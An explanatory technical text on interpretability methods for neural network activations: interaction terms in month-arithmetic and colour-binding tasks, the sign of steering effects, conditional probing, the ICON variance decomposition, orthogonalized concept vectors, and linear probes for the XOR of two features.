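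If the *AB* term represents the interval, it should be the same for January and March, February and April, and all other pairs two months apart. Arora and colleagues tested this with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites the term as a sum of waves over the 12-by-12 grid of months. Each wave has a frequency *k*<sub>*A*</sub> along one side of the grid and *k*<sub>*B*</sub> along the other. Moving both months forward by one leaves a wave unchanged only if *k*<sub>*A*</sub> + *k*<sub>*B*</sub> is a multiple of 12. The "mode fraction" is the share of the term's squared length that comes from these unchanged waves.

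The same number can be computed without a Fourier transform. Average the *AB* term over all pairs of months with the same interval, which gives twelve vectors. Then

mode fraction = average squared length of the twelve vectors / average squared length of the *AB* term

The result is 1 if the term depends only on the interval. For a random term, it would be about 11/121, or 0.09, because the *AB* term has 121 vectors that can vary freely, while a term that depends only on the interval has 11. The corresponding measure for the *ABC* term is 1 if the term depends only on the answer *D*, and would be 11/1,331, or 0.008, for a random term.

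All three pairwise terms had high mode fractions. The *AB* term depended mainly on *B* − *A*, the *BC* term on *C* − *B* and the *CA* term on *A* − *C*. The *ABC* term had little structure of this kind until around layer 18, when it began to depend strongly on the answer. Its share of the variation between prompts rose sharply at the same depth, while the *AB* term's share was falling from its peak at layer 15.

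The pairwise terms have this structure even when the task requires no calculation with intervals. Arora and colleagues wrote control prompts that mention three months but ask only which month follows *C*, or for the second date in a list. On these prompts, the pairwise terms made up little of the total variation but still depended largely on the differences between months. The *ABC* term was negligible.

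### Which terms the model uses

The interventions separated terms that looked similar by the Fourier measure:

| Term | Effect of subtracting it | Effect of keeping only it and the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| *AB* | Largest drop in accuracy around layers 15–17 | Accuracy stays near normal until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
| *ABC* | Sharp drop after layer 17 | Similar to the average alone before layer 17, then better than the unmodified model |
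| *BC* or *CA* | Little change at any layer | Similar to the average alone, with a sharp drop from about layer 15 |

Keeping only the overall average did little harm in the early layers, even though it contains no information about which months are in the prompt, because the model could still recover the months from earlier tokens. By layer 15 it was too late to do so. At that point the *AB* term was enough to preserve accuracy, but the average alone was not.

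Removing the *CA* term hardly matters, which is surprising because the model could have used it to solve the task. The term depends on *C* − *A*, and the answer can also be written as *D* = *B* + (*C* − *A*). For example, May is four months after January, so the answer is four months after March.

Two other explanations are possible. The *CA* term is shorter than the *AB* term, so subtracting it is a smaller change. At layer 15, in one wording, its average length ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 across months, compared with 2.3 to 5.9 for the *AB* term. The *CA* term could also be a backup, which might not show up when the researchers subtracted only one term at a time. But removing the *AB* term alone caused a large drop, so any backup is far from complete. Keeping the *CA* term also gave no clear advantage over keeping the average alone.

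Arora and colleagues also tested whether the two terms that the model uses are connected. They subtracted the *AB* term at layer 15 and repeated the decomposition in later layers. The *ABC* term no longer grew at layer 18. It became somewhat organized by the answer in later layers, but its share of the variation stayed well below normal. The model therefore appears to work out the interval first and then use it to compute the answer.

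Keeping only the *ABC* term in late layers raised accuracy above that of the unmodified model. The task's design helps explain this. If any two of the three months are fixed, every answer is equally likely as the third varies, so a term that depends on only one or two months can't identify the answer by itself. Once the model has computed the answer, such terms may only add irrelevant preferences for particular months. Arora and colleagues suggest that these terms interfere with the computation in the last few layers. The edit is not a practical way to improve the model, because computing the *ABC* term for one prompt requires running the other 1,727 combinations.

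### Changing the interval

Subtraction shows that the *AB* term matters, but not that the model uses it as an interval. To test this, Arora and colleagues averaged the *AB* term for each interval, subtracted the current interval's average from a different interval's, and added the resulting vector to the activation. If the model uses the interval, making it four months longer should move the answer four months later. Steering with these vectors worked best between layers 15 and 17. From layer 18 onwards, the corresponding vectors for the answer, computed from the *ABC* term, worked better.

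Each of these steering vectors is an ordinary difference in mean activations between all prompts with one interval and all prompts with another. Whether the vector is an interaction between the two months or a main effect of the interval depends on how we label the prompts, as with colour and ownership in Othello.

The *AB* term also transferred to a similar task. The researchers wrote prompts about hours of the day, then replaced the *AB* term in a months prompt with the term from the hours prompt that used the same numbers. This restored the accuracy lost by subtracting the term. Transfer from months to hours was less successful and left accuracy below that of the unmodified model. Steering with vectors from both domains shifted the answers similarly to steering within one domain, so the two tasks seem to share much of their representation of an interval.

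Transferring the *ABC* term directly between domains was unreliable. Transfer improved when Arora and colleagues first rotated the main directions of one domain's term to match those of the other. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the wordings and tested it on the rest. The domains therefore seem to arrange their answers in similar ways but along different directions. This is plausible for a term close to the output, where the model has to produce different words for months and hours.

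The main results held in all seven base models tested, which were Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They also held for weekdays and musical notes. In every case, subtracting the *AB* term was harmful in earlier layers than subtracting the *ABC* term, and subtracting the other two pairwise terms had little effect. The shift from *AB* to *ABC* was more gradual in the Gemma models. However, all of these tasks involve the same calculation on a repeating cycle, and most natural tasks don't have such a clear rule for what an interaction term should represent.

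### Two entities and one question

In the calendar task, the correct answer depends entirely on the combination of all three months. Shu studied a task in which the answer does not depend on the largest interaction at all. A prompt states that Lina wears red and Niko wears blue, for example, and then asks for the colour that one of them wears. Let *a* and *b* be the two people's colours, coded −1 or +1, and let *r* be +1 if the question is about the first person and −1 if it is about the second. The correct answer is then

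(*a* + *b*)/2 + *r*(*a* − *b*)/2

which equals *a* when *r* is +1 and *b* when *r* is −1. It contains no *ab* term, since whether the two colours match is irrelevant to the question.

Shu decomposed the output of attention layers at the name in the question, first holding the queried person fixed. The shares in the first four rows below are fractions of the squared length of the two main effects and their interaction. Each pair of cosines compares the conditional directions for the first and the second feature.

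| Middle layer | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, interaction share | 48.91% | 82.49% | 64.97% |
| Two attributes, cosines | −0.38, −0.26 | −0.82, −0.81 | −0.60, −0.60 |
| Subject-number agreement, interaction share | 0.71% | 5.78% | 9.44% |
| Subject-number agreement, cosines | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.59 |
| Two attributes, *AB* share when the queried person also varies | 0.40% | 29.31% | 12.30% |

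The negative cosines mean that changing Lina from blue to red moves the activation in broadly opposite directions depending on what Niko wears. If the two main effects are equally long, the cosine is negative whenever the interaction share is above one-third. In the early layers that Shu measured, the shares were between 9 and 22% and the cosines were positive.

The contrast case was subject-number agreement, where the two features were the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject and of another noun. For these sentences, the same models at the same depth had small interactions and positive cosines, so the reversal is not a general property of these layers.

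The last row comes from a separate set of prompts in which the question also varied. Most of the variation in those activations reflected which person the question named, as expected at the position of the name. This increases the total variation and so lowers the *AB* share.

The *AB* term was mostly the same whichever person the question named. This shared part made up 82 to 94% of the squared length of the interaction between the two colours. Shu estimated a single direction from 128 training groups of prompts and tested it on 64 groups with other names, where it accounted for 84.88% of the term's squared length in GPT-2, 79.86% in Qwen and 89.03% in Llama. Both sets used the same colours and sentence patterns, so the test shows transfer across names only.

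Other experiments suggest that the interaction term partly detects repeated words. Shu wrote prompts in which two different words could stand for the same colour category, such as "crimson" and "cherry" for red. When entities in the same category had different colour words, the interaction share fell from 5.45% to 0.45% in GPT-2, from 47.99% to 6.00% in Qwen and from 56.16% to 7.94% in Llama.

The models also computed the interaction for attributes they didn't need. In prompts that gave each entity a colour and a shape, the interaction between the two colours or the two shapes was about as large whether the question concerned that attribute or the other one. In Llama, for instance, the share was 57.64% for the attribute in the question and 58.37% for the other one. As with the *CA* term in the calendar task, a strong and orderly interaction is weak evidence that the current answer depends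 on it.

### Why the same edit can have opposite effects

The *AB* term has some influence on the output. Shu removed it from test prompts, then added a direction estimated from other names. This brought the models' preference for the correct colour closer to its original value than adding a random vector of the same length did. The advantage was only 0.0002 logits (a logit is the model's raw score for a token) in GPT-2, 0.0053 in Qwen and 0.0091 in Llama. By comparison, swapping the order of the two facts changed the same preference by about 1.6 logits in Llama.

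A term that records whether the colours match can only indirectly influence which colour the model chooses. Suppose Lina wears red and Niko wears blue. An edit to the *AB* term adds the same vector whether the question is about Lina or Niko. If the vector raises the score of "red" relative to "blue" by the same amount both times, it helps the answer about Lina as much as it harms the answer about Niko, so its average effect on choosing the right colour is zero. The edit has a net effect only if the model responds to it differently in the two cases.

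To make this precise, let *κ*(*a*,*b*,*r*) be the sensitivity of the output in one condition, meaning how fast the score of one colour minus that of the other changes as the activation moves along the vector *v*. The edit adds *abεv*, where *ε* is its strength, so the score changes by about *abεκ*. The preference for the correct colour is the average of (*ar* − *br*) times the score over all eight conditions. Since *a*² = *b*² = 1, the edit changes this preference by

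*ε* × average of (*br* − *ar*)*κ*(*a*,*b*,*r*)

If *κ* is the same in every condition, the average is zero. Otherwise the sign of the average depends on which conditions are more sensitive. Later layers are nonlinear, so these sensitivities depend on the rest of the activation and can change between kinds of prompt.

Shu observed such a change of sign in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the same vector at the same strength in two kinds of prompt. In simple prompts, such as "Rachel is orange. Simon is purple. The color of Rachel is", the edit increased the preference for the correct colour by 3.04 thousandths of a logit. In prompts that first explained that crimson and cherry mean red and that navy and denim mean blue, the edit reduced it by 2.23 thousandths. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. In Llama and GPT-2, the effect was positive in both kinds of prompt.

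The experiment doesn't show what caused the reversal. The prompts differed in length, wording and answer colours, and any of these could have changed the sensitivities. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length had larger effects than the *AB* direction, at 10.38 thousandths in the simple prompts and 3.47 thousandths in the others. The *AB* direction is therefore not especially powerful for controlling the answer.

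The edit has opposing effects through different routes in the later layers, which makes the sign of the total easier to reverse. Shu measured these effects by holding selected attention and feed-forward layers at their unedited outputs. For one set of prompts in Llama, the edit changed the preference by −0.0127 logits per unit of strength through the selected attention layers alone, and by +0.0060 through routes that used both kinds of layer. The total was −0.0074, so a modest change in either contribution could alter it considerably.

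Shu's single-author preprint covers three small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and the effects on the output are tiny. But the algebra applies to steering in general, regardless of model size. A direction can transfer to new inputs without its effect transferring too. Arora and colleagues' interval vectors worked across wordings and even between months and hours, but all of those prompts required the same calculation. For a direction meant to work more widely, researchers would need to report its effect separately for each kind of prompt, because effects of opposite sign could cancel out in an average.

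## Measuring what one concept adds beyond the others

A factorial design needs examples of every combination of labels. This is impractical when one feature is the identity of a word, which has thousands of values, or when an audit involves thirty correlated labels such as age, income and blood pressure. Researchers can instead keep the data as they are and use regression to account for the information they already have. Conditional probing does this when predicting a label from activations. Variance partitioning predicts the activations from the labels and divides the explained variance among them.

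### Conditional probing

Most English words almost always belong to the same part of speech. A linear probe on the embedding layer of the language model RoBERTa therefore identifies the part of speech correctly for 90.8% of words, even though this layer processes each word without its context. To find out what a deeper layer adds, researchers often train another probe on that layer and subtract the embedding probe's performance from the new probe's.

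*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out a flaw in this subtraction. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words like "walk", whose class depends on context. A probe on this layer would do worse overall than a probe on the embeddings, so the subtraction would give a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly the information the embeddings lack.

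Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. Let *z* be the baseline representation, here the embedding, and *x* the activation under study. They train:

- a probe on [*z*; *x*], the two vectors joined end to end
- a probe on [*z*; 0], with zeros in place of the activation

The result is the performance of the probe on [*z*; *x*] minus that of the probe on [*z*; 0]. Information that the embedding already supplies does not affect this difference, whether or not the activation also contains it.

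Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits. Let *V* be a family of probes, such as all linear classifiers. The V-entropy of a label *Y* given an input *R* is the lowest average loss that any probe *f* in the family can reach:

*H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *R*) = lowest average of −log<sub>2</sub> *f*(*Y* | *R*)

where *f*(*Y* | *R*) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The conditional V-information is the reduction in V-entropy from adding the activation:

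*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*x* → *Y* | *z*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *z*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *z*, *x*)

If *V* contained every possible function, this would be ordinary conditional mutual information, which does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a simple classifier can find the topic only in the plain text. Restricting the family of probes makes the measure depend on how accessible the information is.

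Subtracting the baseline estimates *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *z*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *x*) instead. The conditional measure exceeds this by *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *x*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *z*, *x*), which is the information about *Y* that the embedding adds to the activation because a probe can no longer read it from the deeper layer.

### What conditioning changed in two older models

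Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, which has two contextual layers, and RoBERTa, which has twelve. Both models date from before 2020, so the results are mainly useful as an example of how the comparison can change a conclusion. The table shows information about part of speech, measured in bits.

| Layer | Subtracting the embedding baseline | Conditioning on the embedding |
|---|---|---|
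| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa, layer 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

RoBERTa loses a fifth of its information about part of speech between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but only 3% when measured by conditioning. The model therefore loses mostly information that the word alone would reveal, and keeps nearly all the information from context.

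Conditioning mattered less for other properties. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, conditioning reduced the loss between the same layers from 14% to 10%. For named entities and sentiment, the trend across layers stayed much the same. In the first layer of ELMo, the conditional estimate for sentiment was 0.17 bits and the subtracted one was 0.18. The exact conditional value cannot be lower than the exact subtracted one, so differences of about 0.01 bits are within the error of the method.

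### Why a linear probe can miss an interaction

Giving a probe a label as an extra input differs from holding that label fixed. For example, in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied, the direction separating true from false statements reverses when a statement contains "not". In the simplest version, the activation contains a single number *x* = *ab*, where *a* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *b* is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones.

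An analyst wants to know what the activation reveals about truth beyond polarity, and gives a linear probe both *b* and *x*. The probe computes a score *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* and should answer "true" when the score is positive:

| Statement | *b* | *x* | Score | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | +1 | +1 | *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> | Positive |
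| True, negated | −1 | −1 | *w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub> | Positive |
| False, plain | +1 | −1 | *w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> | Negative |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub> | Negative |

The two scores for true statements add up to 2*w*<sub>0</sub>, and so do the two scores for false statements. No weights can work, because *w*<sub>0</sub> would have to be positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the four cells are equally common, the best linear probe gives every statement a 50% chance of being true. Its V-entropy is 1 bit with or without the activation, so the conditional V-information is zero, even though *x* and *b* together determine truth exactly.

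Adding the product *bx* as an input solves the problem, because *bx* = *a*. Fitting one probe to plain statements and another to negated ones has the same effect, since a probe with *b*, *x* and *bx* as inputs can use different weights for each value of *b*. If *x* is a full activation instead of a single number, adding the products doubles the length of the probe's input. A probe with a hidden layer could also learn the product. Hewitt and colleagues allow such probes in their theory but used only linear ones in their experiments.

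The same limitation may affect their results on part of speech. In a linear probe, the embedding and the activation contribute separately to the score, so a given change in the activation has the same effect for every word. Houghton and colleagues found that the change from verb to noun differs greatly between words. A linear conditional probe may therefore underestimate how much information the later layers contain about a word's part of speech.

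### Conditioning on a label or on a representation

When analysts condition on a label, they know what they have held fixed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this with a model's training cutoff, the date after which it has seen no data. If a test consists of easy questions about events before the cutoff and questions about later events, a probe for correct answers can succeed just by detecting mentions of recent years. The paper therefore adds obscure questions about earlier events, many of which the model answers incorrectly, and fits the probe only to questions about events before the cutoff. The cutoff label is then constant, so it cannot explain any accuracy above that of always predicting the more common outcome.

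Conditioning on a baseline representation accounts for whatever the chosen probes can read from it, but doesn't hold any particular feature constant. It may control for too little if the baseline contains a confounding feature in a form that a linear probe can't read, because the activation can then improve prediction just by making that feature readable. It may also control for too much. A word embedding contains much more than the word's usual part of speech, including aspects of its meaning, and conditioning removes the contribution of all of this. A positive result therefore shows that the activation makes the label easier to predict, but not which feature is responsible.

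Recent studies also still use subtraction. The study of confabulation subtracts the accuracy of a classifier given only features of the prompt, such as its year, topic, length and keywords. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) compares a probe on a contextual layer of Qwen3.8 27B with the same probe on the embedding layer. Subtraction is a cautious test when the probe on the contextual layer does better, because it can only understate what that layer adds, but it is a poor test when that probe does worse.

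### Baselines taken from the input

The baseline can also be part of the input, chosen to suit the question. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) applied this version of conditional probing to small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies. The models received each study's result and sampling variance, but had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. Garg probed for the combined precision of the studies, which depends on both kinds of variation, with the sampling variances as the baseline.

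When Garg changed the test data so that sampling variance dominated, the activations' contribution to the explained variance (*R*²) fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most a linear decoder could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations still supplied about 95% of what was available. A conditional gain therefore depends on the data as well as the network, and a lower gain on a different dataset doesn't by itself show that the representation is worse. Comparisons between datasets need an estimate of the maximum possible gain.

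Garg also calculated how well simple descriptions of the input predict the labels in four well-known probing studies. For text, the descriptions were counts of short sequences of letters or words. For Othello, they were records of which player placed each disc, without the colour changes caused by captures.

| Label | Measure | Input description alone | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | *R*² | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
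| Location of places in New York City | *R*² | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares, black/white/empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares, mine/theirs/empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and status of simulated chatbot users | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

Probes for the attributes of chatbot users add almost nothing to what the wording reveals. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text is full of clues to it. For truth probes, transfer between datasets is much better evidence that they detect more than wording, because the words that identify a true number comparison don't help identify a true translation.

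The result for black and white discs shows the weakness of subtraction again. The probe scores below the baseline, and Garg concludes that disc placement accounts for its accuracy. But the activations encode ownership, which gives the colour once the turn is known, so they do add information about colour. Adding the turn to a linear probe would not help, because colour is the product of ownership and turn, as in the example with truth and negation.

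### Why concept vectors absorb correlated concepts

Probes and concept vectors usually treat one label at a time. If *a* and *b* are balanced labels with correlation *ρ*, and their effects *A* and *B* do not interact, regressing the activation on *a* alone gives *A* + *ρB* (half the difference in means) instead of *A*. Regressing on both labels separates the two effects, as long as some examples have conflicting labels.

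Nicolson and colleagues define a vector for one concept as entangled with another if every example of the other concept scores higher on the vector than every example without it. They are concerned with the effect on the sensitivity scores of Kim and colleagues, which come from small steps along the vector. If *g* is the gradient of the output, the effect of a small step along *A* + *ρB* is proportional to

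*g*·*A* + *ρ*(*g*·*B*)

Even if the output doesn't depend on the first concept, so that *g*·*A* = 0, the second concept can make the score high.

### Four ways to divide shared variance

When labels are correlated, they explain some of the same variance in the activations, and statisticians have several ways to divide this shared variance. The marginal *R*² of a label is the share of variance it explains on its own. The partial *R*², as used here, is the drop in explained variance when that label is removed from a regression on all the labels. The Shapley *R*² is the variance the label adds to the regression, averaged over every possible order of adding the labels. Sequential allocation uses one fixed order and credits each label with the variance it explains beyond the earlier ones.

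Suppose two balanced labels have a correlation of 0.8, the network represents them along orthogonal directions, and half the variance is unrelated noise. The table compares a network that represents only *b* with one that represents both.

| Measure | Only *b* represented: *a* | Only *b* represented: *b* | Both represented: *a* | Both represented: *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
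| Marginal *R*² | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Partial *R*² | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Shapley *R*² | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Sequential, *b* first | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Marginal *R*² gives a positive score to a concept that the network doesn't represent. Partial *R*² avoids this error but understates the concepts that the network does represent, because it doesn't assign the variance they share with other concepts to any of them. Sequential allocation gives exactly the right shares for the first network, but for the second it gives *a* only about a third of its true share.

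With unlimited data, the squared coefficients from a joint regression would be correct in both cases. With limited data, correlation between the labels makes the coefficients less precise. At a correlation of 0.8, their sampling variance is about 2.8 times what it would be for uncorrelated labels, from the formula 1/(1 − 0.8²). The errors also add up over the many entries of an activation. This is a serious problem for audits with dozens of concepts and a few hundred labelled examples.

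### The ICON decomposition

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, designed a sequential method for such audits. Its purpose is to find shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer classifier's use of marks on the skin instead of the lesion. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the labels for all concepts into one matrix *C*, with a row for each example, and add the outcome that the network predicts as another column. Put the activations from one layer into a matrix *H*. Scale every column of both matrices to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
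2. Find a weighted sum of activation entries, *Hu*, and a weighted sum of labels, *Cv*, with the largest possible covariance, where *u* and *v* have length one. This is partial least squares.
3. Subtract what each sum explains from its own matrix and repeat step 2 on the remainders. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the matrices.
4. For each pair, calculate how much of the layer's variance the labels explain through *Hu*.
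5. Within each pair, rank the labels by their squared weights in *v*. Add them to a regression for *Hu* in that order, and credit each label with the extra variance it explains. Sum each label's credits over all pairs.

The shares of the labels and the unexplained share add up to 1 in every layer, so an analyst can track a concept's share from layer to layer. Including the outcome prevents a concept from getting credit just because it correlates with the class the network predicts.

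Steps 2 and 3 replace a large set of correlated labels with a few uncorrelated combinations, which makes the regression more stable. Step 5 divides the shared variance among the concepts. The data do not determine a unique division, so Rane and colleagues describe this step as a convention, chosen to reduce false alarms in screening.

### How well ICON performs

Rane and colleagues tested the method on 90 classifiers of artificial images, with a pool of 100 candidate concepts. Only 15 of the concepts influenced the images. Sixty of the other 85 were correlated with one of those 15, at strengths between 0.2 and 0.6. For each classifier, every method received 500 images and labels for 30 concepts from the pool. Rane and colleagues calculated each concept's true importance from how much the layer's activations varied with it.

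They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, after scaling each set of shares to add up to 1. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal *R*²) |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial *R*²) |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial *R*²) |

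When the researchers supplied all 100 concepts, ICON's error in the second-from-last layer was about 0.20, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the other methods. But in the test with 30 concepts, partial *R*² matched ICON at that layer when it had about 5,000 images instead of 500. Much of ICON's advantage therefore comes from working better with small samples. This is useful in medicine, where labels are expensive, but matters less for language models when researchers can generate labelled text cheaply.

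The simulation also suits the rule in step 5. The variables that influenced the images were independent of one another, so the only concepts correlated with an important one were irrelevant copies. Giving all the shared variance to the strongest label is then correct, as in the first network of the worked example. The simulation did not include two correlated concepts that both influenced the images, a case in which the rule can hide the weaker concept.

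The test on skin lesions used a network that Rane and colleagues trained on photographs without any microscope artifacts. They then made nine test sets by adding an artificial microscope lens to a growing share of the melanoma images and to no others, which raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network had never seen the lens in training, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers on every test set. The score from a linear probe rose with the correlation and reached 12%. These percentages are shares of the combined scores for nine artifacts and nine diagnoses.

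A method that ignored artifacts would also pass this test, so Rane and colleagues trained other networks on data in which 10 to 90% of melanoma images contained the lens. ICON's importance score for the lens at the output rose to 43%. In early layers, ICON found the lens in both the clean network and one that had learned the shortcut, but in the clean network the lens disappeared before the output. A linear probe tests whether the lens is readable at a layer, whereas ICON measures how much of the layer's variance the lens accounts for, so their scores can differ without either being wrong. In this experiment, the share of variance was more useful for detecting shortcuts.

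One network predicts binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, and almost none of it to drinking once sex was included. When the researchers retrained the network on data where sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of its success had therefore depended on sex, though the scans may also contain a weak signal of another kind, since accuracy stayed 3.3 points above chance.

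A concept that accounts for a small share of the variance can still affect the output. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed only 0.4% of the variance to the scan date, but a separate statistical test found that the predictions depended on this date after accounting for age and seven other concepts. The same test found no significant effect of employment status, which the linear probe had ranked highest after age. Most retired people are older, so a probe can predict employment status from a network that represents only age.

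### Where interactions go in a variance partition

The matrix in ICON contains the concepts and the outcome but no products of concepts, so the method measures only additive effects. In the example with sentiment and subject matter, the interaction accounted for 64% of the variation between four equal cells, and ICON would count that part as unexplained. Rane and colleagues warn that the unexplained share can come from missing concepts or from nonlinear encoding, and that they cannot tell these apart. Interactions between labelled concepts are another source. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer tested.

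When the cells contain unequal numbers of sentences, part of an interaction can also appear as a main effect. Suppose three-quarters of both the positive and the negative sentences are about science. The product *ab* then has a correlation of 0.5 with sentiment, so an additive regression attributes a quarter of the interaction's variance to sentiment.

An analyst could add products of the labels as extra columns, though their number grows quickly with the number of concepts. The result then depends on how the labels are coded. If both labels are coded 0 or 1, their product is correlated with each of them even in balanced data, and the rule in step 5 may attribute a main effect's variance to the product, or the reverse. Subtracting each label's mean before multiplying avoids this in a balanced two-by-two design. Rane and colleagues did not test ICON with products.

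### Making concept vectors orthogonal

Another approach is to correct the concept vectors themselves. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from vectors that amount to differences in means and adjust them all together to minimize

*L*<sub>concept</sub> + *α*‖*CC*<sup>T</sup> − *I*<sub>*n*</sub>‖²

Here each row of *C* is the vector for one of *n* concepts, *CC*<sup>T</sup> contains the cosines between them, and *I*<sub>*n*</sub> is the identity matrix. The first term fits each vector to its own label, and the second penalizes any pair of vectors that is not orthogonal. The weight *α* balances the two terms. If *α* is too large, the vectors become orthogonal but no longer represent their concepts.

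For 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, values of *α* between 0.0001 and 1 made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal without reducing, on average, how well they separated the examples. Among individual concepts, separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

The orthogonal vectors also had fewer side effects. In example images, steering an image generator along the original vector for "necktie" also added moustaches and glasses, since neckties in the dataset appear mostly on men. The orthogonal vector added only the necktie. In another test, the researchers put timestamps on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier much less accurate on clean images. When the researchers removed the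 orthogonal vector instead, the classifier performed well on both clean and timestamped images.

Whether orthogonalization is justified depends on why the vectors overlap. Suppose the network represents two concepts at right angles with equal strength, and the vectors overlap only because the labels are correlated. Rotating both vectors apart equally until they are at right angles then recovers the true directions exactly.

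If the network's own directions are 45 degrees apart, the same correction introduces an error. It turns each vector by 22.5 degrees. A step of length 1 along the first concept's corrected vector then equals a step of 1.31 along that concept's true direction plus a step of 0.54 backwards along the second concept's, so steering towards the first concept would suppress the second. Joint regression and ICON separate concepts using the correlations between labels, so they do not need to assume that the network's directions are orthogonal.

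Erogullari and colleagues check the corrected vectors mainly by how well they separate examples with and without each concept, but good separation does not guarantee that a vector has the right direction. The artificial timestamps would allow the stricter test used by Pahde and colleagues, who compared vectors with the actual change in activation.

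## Linear probes for arbitrary combinations of features

The interaction term in the four-cell formula is the direction of the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two labels. The XOR is true when exactly one label is true. A linear probe can read it whenever the interaction term is large compared with the scatter within cells, even if the term accounts for little of the total variance. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks reported that probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of every pair of features tested, even when there was no obvious reason for the model to combine them. Marks had expected otherwise, because the result seems to imply that ordinary probes should generalize much worse than they do.

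### Why AND is easier to read than XOR

Let *a* and *b* be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The sum *a* + *b* is 0 if neither feature is present, 1 if one is, and 2 if both are. A threshold at 1.5 gives AND and a threshold at 0.5 gives OR, so if a model represents two features along separate directions, a linear probe can read both combinations even if the model represents nothing else. XOR is true only for the middle value, which no single threshold can isolate. Other weights for *a* and *b* don't help, for the same reason that no linear probe could recover truth from polarity and the product of the two labels.

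If the effects of the two features add, the four cell means lie at the corners of a parallelogram. There are 16 ways to label the corners yes or no, and a straight line can produce all of them except XOR and its opposite. A linear probe can produce all 16 if the four means don't lie in one plane, which happens when the interaction term points outside the plane of the two main effects.

A model may create such a term by giving AND a direction of its own, since

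*a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*)

Marks gives the example of the features "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan". Their conjunction identifies a particular person, so it is useful for a model to represent it separately. A linear probe can then compute the XOR of the two features by adding them and subtracting twice their conjunction.

Even the AND of two features may not be linearly separable when each feature is. A reader of Marks's argument proposed an example with two quantities spread evenly between 0 and 1, where each feature is present when its quantity exceeds 0.5. A linear probe can read either feature perfectly, but AND is true only in one quarter of the square formed by the two quantities, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest. The best diagonal line is right 92% of the time for AND and 67% for XOR. AND and OR are guaranteed to be linearly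 separable only if activations cluster tightly around the mean for each combination of feature values.

### Probes for unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B

Marks was responding to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had suggested that a model in one experiment represented the XOR of two features, and guessed that this was common. Marks tested the stronger claim that whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also represents their XOR.

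The test used 1,500 plain and 1,500 negated city statements from Marks and Tegmark. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the plain statements and their negations, put "Bob:" before the others, and took the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. Each statement then had three labels, for speaker, negation and truth. Probes trained on 80% of the statements predicted the XOR of speaker and negation, which is true when a statement either comes from Alice or contains "not", but not both. Their accuracy on the other 20% was perfect or nearly perfect, although it is hard to see why a model would need this XOR.

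Marks also centred the plain and negated statements separately, by subtracting each group's average activation. In the four-cell formula, this removes the main effect of negation and leaves the interaction unchanged. A linear probe could no longer detect negation, but it could still recover the XOR of speaker and negation.

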